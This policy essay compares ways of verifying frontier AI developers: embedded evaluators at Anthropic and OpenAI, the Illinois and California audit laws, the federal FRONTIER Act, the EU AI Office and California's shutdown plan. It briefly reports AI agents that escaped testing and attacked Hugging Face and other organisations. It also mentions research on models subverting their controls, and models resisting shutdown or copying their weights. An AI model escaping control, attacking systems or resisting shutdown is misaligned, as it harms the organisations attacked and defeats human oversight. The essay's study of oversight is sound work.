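*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. For example, if a framework requires certain filters on any model that passes a biology threshold, the reviewer would look for the test results, the date the filters went live and the name of whoever approved the release. The paper discusses who could do the review, what they could read, how they would judge compliance,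 what they would publish, what should follow from the findings and when to do it. It offers minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each, so a developer could start small.

Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to help developers follow their safety frameworks and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They acknowledge that reviews cost money, put confidential information at risk and may damage a developer's reputation. A compliance review needs no agreed measure of danger, so it is easier to do now than most of what Brundage and colleagues want. But, as with ISO 14001, a developer can pass with a lax framework.

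### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, after a run of incidents that included the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and could report incidents to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

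Evaluators' right to publish was harder to settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

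Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

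Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a separate and fairly narrow job:

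- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
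- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Transluce faces tighter publishing restrictions at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. The lack of public results on internal models is a serious gap for readers worried about portfolio blindness, because outsiders can't test those models themselves. Transluce will, though, publish which requests for further access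 OpenAI refused.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes a term that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees its assessors can talk to freely, though they can ask for others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

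Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

By the start of December, Anthropic had given one outside team broad access, while OpenAI had agreed to four limited pilots that fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It already plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

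METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to an AAL-2 audit. To complete one, METR would have to repeat some of Anthropic's tests, confirm that it was examining the models customers use, and compare release decisions with policy. The October announcement marked the start of METR's work under these terms, so it doesn't show that METR has finished an AAL-2 audit. The work could not reach AAL-3 under the present terms, because that level requires full access to the models and Anthropic withholds their architecture. OpenAI's pilots include some AAL-2 methods, such as reviewing internal tests, but each is too narrow to support a conclusion about the company.

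### The Illinois audit law

Both developers offered this access voluntarily. Illinois is the first American state to require an annual audit by law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts a year later.

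The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies that duty to "large frontier developers". These developers have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that only qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins.

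The audit covers compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, which requires a developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The act defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its weights and manages the risks of internal use. Illinois doesn't set the thresholds itself. This legally required audit is close to the review that Homewood and colleagues proposed.

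The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Under the audit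 clause, even these officials are entitled only to a redacted version, which seems odd in a law meant to inform the state.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty clause covers only developers, so it does not penalize careless auditors.

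The act doesn't specify how much assurance an audit must give. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" and for experience with technical experts, but it doesn't require the auditor to test a model. One auditor could therefore comply by checking documents and conducting interviews, while another repeats the developer's experiments. Readers would have to work out the difference from each report's description of methods. Requiring each report to state an AAL, or something like it, would be a simple improvement.

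### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Deep audits are expensive by the standards of factory certification. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies covered by the Illinois law, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of their revenue. Cost is a stronger objection when audits are voluntary, because a careful developer then spends money and staff time that a careless rival does not. The Illinois penalties only partly correct this, because the maximum for a first skipped audit is about the price of an AAL-2 audit.

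Secrecy is the harder objection. Each outsider with access to training methods or weights gives thieves another target and might later work for a rival. Other industries limit this danger. In mergers, for instance, small "clean teams" read confidential files but take no part in business decisions that the files could influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar teams for AI, along with monitored computers and secure testing environments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

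These measures can stop auditors from leaking information. They help the public less, because the details a developer considers its most valuable secrets may also be the evidence that a model is dangerous. If the developer redacts that evidence, readers must trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing what supports it. METR and Transluce both have the right to say publicly that a redaction matters. That right is probably the best protection short of giving a regulator the full report.

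The shortage of auditors may be the most serious limit for now. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with employee-level access would each have as much to read as an employee, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

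Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, and that an accreditation programme help the field grow without lowering its standards. Bigger firms could supply more staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. But Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so the extra staff it supplied would have a conflict of interest (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

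Some protections for trade secrets would make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between them, and its staff could not compare how the two companies handle the same risk.

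## The case for private verifiers licensed by government

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own embedded evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. Under a licensing system, a government would decide who may verify developers and could stop a careless verifier from working. Supporters of licensing want the verifiers to remain private because they doubt that a government can hire enough specialists, or rewrite its rules fast enough, to do the job itself.

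### How a regulatory market works

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, companies must buy regulation from a private regulator that holds a government licence. Applied to the electroplating works, it would go roughly like this:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum amount of zinc in the river.
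2. Private organisations apply for licences, and each has to convince the government that its methods would achieve that result.
3. Each licensed regulator writes its own rules. One might require weekly samples, while another installs sensors that report every minute.
4. The works chooses a regulator, pays it and follows its rules. It can later switch to a competitor.
5. The government keeps measuring the river. If the plants under one regulator exceed the limit, that regulator has to improve or lose its licence.

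Unlike an ISO certifier, a private regulator writes the rules and is accountable for results, such as the condition of a river. The scheme also addresses Roht-Arriaza's objection that ISO 14001 lets companies set their own goals, because companies would no longer do so.

### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, has promoted a version that offers developers legal protection for taking part. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes Fathom's plan for states to set up voluntary certification, with third-party panels testing AI models and applications. A company that stayed out would only miss that protection, whereas Hadfield and Clark's scheme would make it illegal to refuse to choose a regulator.

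The 2025 version of SB 813, a Californian bill backed by Fathom, could have given developers substantial protection. It included a legal presumption in their favour when someone sued over a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account. Under such a presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer had taken proper care, and the pensioner would have to show otherwise, probably without having seen the developer's records.

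The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of protection. The version that returned had much weaker protection.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 sets rules for auditors in general, and SB 813 creates a higher status that auditors can apply for. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

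From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework would probably count. An evaluator that only tests how well a model answers questions about pathogens might not need to register.

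Registration mostly requires disclosure. The auditor lists the California laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and submits a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It does not test auditors' competence before registering them. Each audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but the agency may not learn that a team lacks them until someone complains.

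The independence rules bar an auditor from any audit where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. An auditor also may not evaluate anything it materially helped to design, build or run for the client.

An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person had material responsibility for its subject or took a material part in it. The rule covers former employees of the audited company, so an engineer who left a developer's biosecurity team in March could not audit that team's filters in October.

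Auditors face fewer limits on moving to the companies they audit. They may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, but they can apply the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. The lack of a waiting period matters in such a small field because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

The audit report must contain:

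- the scope, objectives and results, with the evidence behind the results
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the scope
- anything the auditor could not assess, and any gaps in the evidence or access
- measures that would fix each fault, where appropriate
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

California's rules, unlike ISO's, let auditors recommend remedies that they may later have to check. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years, which could help investigators after an accident.

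Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards automatically satisfy the independence and reporting rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors who violate the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General, after notice and a chance to correct the violation.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told a hearing that no objective standards exist for judging the quality of an AI auditor. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version of the bill.

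### California's designated verifiers

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop the criteria, which must take account of an applicant's technical staff, its independence and how it handles conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but the fee may not depend on the results.

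Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, which resembles step 2 of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. But SB 813 omits step 1, because it sets no level of safety that an IVO's clients must reach.

It has also left out most of step 5. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the law lists factors these should consider, including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. The list doesn't include approving a model that later turns out to be dangerous, although the agency could perhaps treat a bad enough mistake as evidence of incompetence. Each IVO reports once a year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at its clients.

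An earlier version of the law, from 2026, would have created a Standards and Safety Commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omits both provisions.

SB 813 includes a clause to limit duplicate work. As far as practicable, the agency must accept reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided they also meet California's. A law firm suggests in a summary on Mondaq that this could help companies with audits under ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, an accountants' framework for examining a service company's controls, though they would still need to check for gaps. The law names neither framework. The clause is in a section about designating IVOs and places no duties on developers, so it's unclear what a developer's existing certificate would replace.

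The protection from lawsuits is now one sentence, under which an audit that followed a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a case over harm from an AI system. The court may consider the audit but doesn't have to presume anything from it. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer. If the auditor warned that a filter was easy to bypass and the developer released the model anyway, the pensioner's lawyer would want to show the jury the auditor's report.

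### What the governor's order speeds up

Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms 1 December 2027 as the date for the register. Secondary sources disagree about this date, and Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
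| Open the register and start registering auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Registration will therefore be optional for about 13 months. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including requiring large developers to host IVOs on site.

### The federal bill and Virginia's study

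The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to a regulatory market than anything California has passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and write the rules for them.

The bill has two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual compliance audit for "large" frontier developers, meaning those that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The wording closely follows the Illinois law, which also has the auditor check whether the developer kept to its own framework.

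The second applies only to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer with a lax framework could pass the first check and fail the second. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first. The assessment would also cover models used only internally.

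To be good enough, safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that every part of its plan is adequate to achieve this in the models it assesses.

An IVO would lose its licence if the models it verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure came from the developer not carrying it out. This exception seems fair, since an IVO can't force a developer to fix anything, but it gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

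| | Hadfield and Clark | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes, if very large |
| Result the government requires | Set for each industry or risk | None | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The company | The developer | The developer |
| Can a verifier lose its status because its clients are unsafe? | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, unless it warned them and proposed an adequate remedy |

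An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. Developers that break the verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass. Fathom still welcomed the bill, calling it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

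A developer has at least one year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client, so there is no deadline if no applicant qualifies. With only one licensed IVO, all very large developers might have to compete for its services.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors list the Illinois audit law as a target, but not SB 813 or AB 1405, which regulate auditors and place no audit duty on developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum critique of the bill, warns that the ban on state rules could survive even if courts struck down the federal duties.

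In mid-September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs, by either an existing agency or a new one, and recommend legislation. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a bill in early 2027. HB 797 doesn't license anyone or require an audit.

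### What competition improves

A private verifier can pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for a developer. It can also replace a test as soon as a new model makes that test useless, while the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days just to write the first rules. And if several verifiers use different methods, one may notice what the others miss. The bill revokes the licence of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete, which encourages verifiers to keep up.

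But competition rewards thorough work only if whoever chooses the verifier wants it. Suppose one licensed IVO takes six months and often asks for delays, while another takes three weeks and rarely finds anything. Both satisfy the law. A developer in a hurry will prefer the second, and the first may have to relax its methods to stay in business.

Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful so that companies will let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a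 common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A fund would stop a developer from withholding the fee, but a developer that still chose its evaluator could switch to another, so a regulator might also have to assign evaluators.

Under SB 813, an audit may not help a developer much in court, so few may seek one. A strong presumption like the one in the 2025 bill would attract more developers, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient verifier. A state that offers more legal protection therefore needs more confidence in its verifiers.

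Compulsory verification covers developers who would not volunteer, but they may do as little as they can. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent assessments that are just for show. They may both be right, depending on whether the law specifies what a verifier must test.

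The small number of verifiers also weakens the threat to revoke a license. If only two IVOs can assess a frontier model and the government revokes one's license, that IVO's clients have only the other to turn to, or none if it is fully booked. Officials might well keep a mediocre verifier because they have nobody to replace it.

### What the licence-giver has to measure

In the river example, the government can tell which private regulator is failing because it can measure zinc. It would have a much harder time telling which one is failing to prevent catastrophes, because they are rare.

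Suppose, for illustration, that a developer under a strict verifier has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a developer under a lax one has a 1 percent chance. Each verifier has five clients for ten years, or 50 developer-years. The strict verifier's chance of a clean record is 0.999⁵⁰, about 95 percent, and the lax verifier's is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60 percent. The government would more likely than not see two clean records, even though one verifier's clients were ten times as dangerous. If a catastrophe did reveal the difference, the government could revoke the lax verifier's licence only after the harm was done.

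The FRONTIER Act's benefit test has a similar problem. Honest verifiers could disagree about whether a model has a one in 10,000 or a one in a million chance of killing a million people, which is the difference between 100 expected deaths and one. They would also have to estimate benefits such as medicines not yet discovered, and a verifier that wanted to please its client could choose optimistic estimates.

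Measuring something more frequent than catastrophes would help, but is also difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are still hard to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for a federal framework and objects that the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that don't exist yet.

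The government could instead check the verifiers' work directly, much as accreditation bodies watch certifiers carry out audits. It could repeat a sample of their tests, or have two verifiers assess the same model without seeing each other's results. It could also ask a developer to weaken a filter on a test system and see which verifiers notice. Any of these would distinguish careful verifiers from careless ones long before a catastrophe did. But the government would need its own access to frontier models and specialists to judge the results, and the shortage of such specialists was a main reason for turning to private verifiers.

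## The case for direct state supervision

If a government needs its own access and specialists to tell careful verifiers from careless ones, it could use the same access and specialists to supervise developers itself. Supporters of direct supervision think that a verifier whose income depends on developers will find it hard to be strict with them. They add that only a public body can demand a company's files, stop a release and be held accountable by voters for the result.

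### What a market for auditors rewards

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl criticizes Fathom's plan for competing IVOs. Beyond the worry that developers will prefer a lenient IVO, he argues that an IVO risks little by being lenient, because any penalty may come years later and be too small to threaten its survival. He therefore expects IVOs to apply the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and cost.

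In some markets, customers keep standards up. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire safety because their own building could burn down. Scholl doubts that companies buying AI would be as demanding, since they would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Some might even prefer a developer with a lenient IVO because they assume the developer spends its time on features they want.

A regulator could stop developers from shopping around by assigning IVOs at random. Scholl argues that IVOs would then no longer compete to improve the science of testing, which was a main reason for having a market. But the regulator could keep them competing, to satisfy it instead of the developer, by giving more assignments to IVOs that do well when it checks their work. This market would still need a capable public supervisor.

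Like Caroline Siegel-Singh, Scholl takes his evidence mainly from credit ratings, and he doesn't propose a state inspectorate to replace the IVOs. But the pressure that AI evaluators described to Bauer-Kahan has also come up in public. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

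### Powers that a contract cannot give

METR can read much of what is on Anthropic's internal systems because Anthropic agreed to it. OpenAI agreed to less, and another developer could refuse altogether. A government can require the same access from all of them.

A state supervisor can also combine reports from different companies. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, says that developers report incidents but that the Commission still lacks an overall picture. Developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission learned of some cases from the press. An evaluator embedded at a single developer would be even less likely to notice a problem shared by several companies.

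The argument also concerns who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a new model will cause mass deaths at one in 10,000. Whether that is low enough is a political question. The people at risk chose neither the evaluator nor the developer, whereas an elected official can at least lose office for getting the answer wrong. Newsom said in November that leaving regulation to the companies means "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

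### The European AI Office

The European Union has the most developed version of state supervision. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees companies that provide general-purpose models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and that the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Some models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers of these models, including those released under an open licence, must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

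The AI Act gives the Commission four main tools:

- It can require a developer to hand over technical documentation and other information.
- It can test a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by deeper means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
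- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* notes.

The maximum EU fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the AI Office's tools are built around documents and models, and METR, which has desks at Anthropic, may well see more of the company's daily decisions.

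The AI Office began by writing to companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal letters to 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and covered copyright as well as safety. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the Office's scientific panel, whose 60 experts include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

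The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, though several news outlets have called this an investigation. The Commission has not announced any breach or fine. Newsit also relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or be delayed until January.

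It's also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but argues that they do once a model breaks out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and a court may have to decide. Even on the official's reading, the AI Office couldn't act on a model still in testing until it escaped. Virkkunen has said that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, which is hard to reconcile with the official's reading.

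### What the Code asks of outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them and attack them in tests, but it doesn't specify whether insiders or outsiders must do the work. Virkkunen described a stricter rule to reporters in Lisbon, saying that the Act obliges developers to have outside experts test these models.

The more specific duty is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

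Under the Code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the independent testing if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the assessment, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

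Both exceptions are understandable, but they give developers some discretion. The developer first judges whether two models are similar enough, and with so few evaluators available, it might often be able to say truthfully that it found none. The developer also chooses its evaluators, so Scholl's complaint applies in Europe too. The main difference from a private arrangement is that the AI Office can question the result and repeat the tests.

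### Testing by government institutes

Britain and the United States have public bodies that test frontier models, but neither body has the AI Office's powers. In 2023, the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) within a government department. AISI isn't a regulator and has no statutory right to see a developer's models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's predecessor gained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary agreements in August 2024. Later that year, the American and British bodies jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release.

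Government institutes have two advantages over hired auditors. They don't depend on developers for their income, and some of their staff can use classified information, which helps in judging whether a model can provide useful information about nuclear weapons. But they still need developers to give them access to new models. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result might get the next model a week before release instead of a month, or not at all. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download and test them.

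Neither institute can stop a release, however bad its findings are. A government that relied on one of them would need another law or a cooperative developer to act on those findings.

A government may also keep its testing methods secret. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI, but it is not publishing the framework, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. This secrecy weakens the argument from accountability, because voters cannot judge whether officials were strict enough without knowing what the officials tested.

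### California's November recommendations

On 18 November, Newsom presented an 85-page plan that would give California much stronger powers. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. The plan keeps the licensed private verifiers from her work with Clark and adds the state standards that SB 813 lacks.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals, and CalMatters lists more details. The table compares the proposals with current state law.

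| | California law now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write and publish their own frameworks | The state sets a minimum that covers training, development and deployment |
| Outside verification | Voluntary | Compulsory and continuing, by licensed IVOs |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | The state should consider assigning verifiers |
| Critical incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
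| Emergency shutdown | No such power | The state can order one immediately |
| AI that does AI research | No limit | Developers report the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |

IVOs would turn California's standards into test procedures and send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois officials, by contrast, receive a redacted copy. California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) notes the report's concern that audits be accurate assessments of risk and not "regulatory theater".

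The shutdown power is for emergencies in which a developer won't act. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and starts breaking into hospital computers, and its developer refuses to turn it off. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Their order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what went wrong.

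An order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants California to enact the plan, says developers would need a tested shutdown procedure and an independent evaluator to check it. They would have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider getting hold of the shutdown controls.

Wiblin also describes moving the burden of proof, which normally falls on the regulator, to the developer. The developer would have to show that it complies with the rules, and if it couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development. This would matter a great deal in a field with such poor measurements, because a developer could no longer benefit from nobody being able to prove that its model is dangerous.

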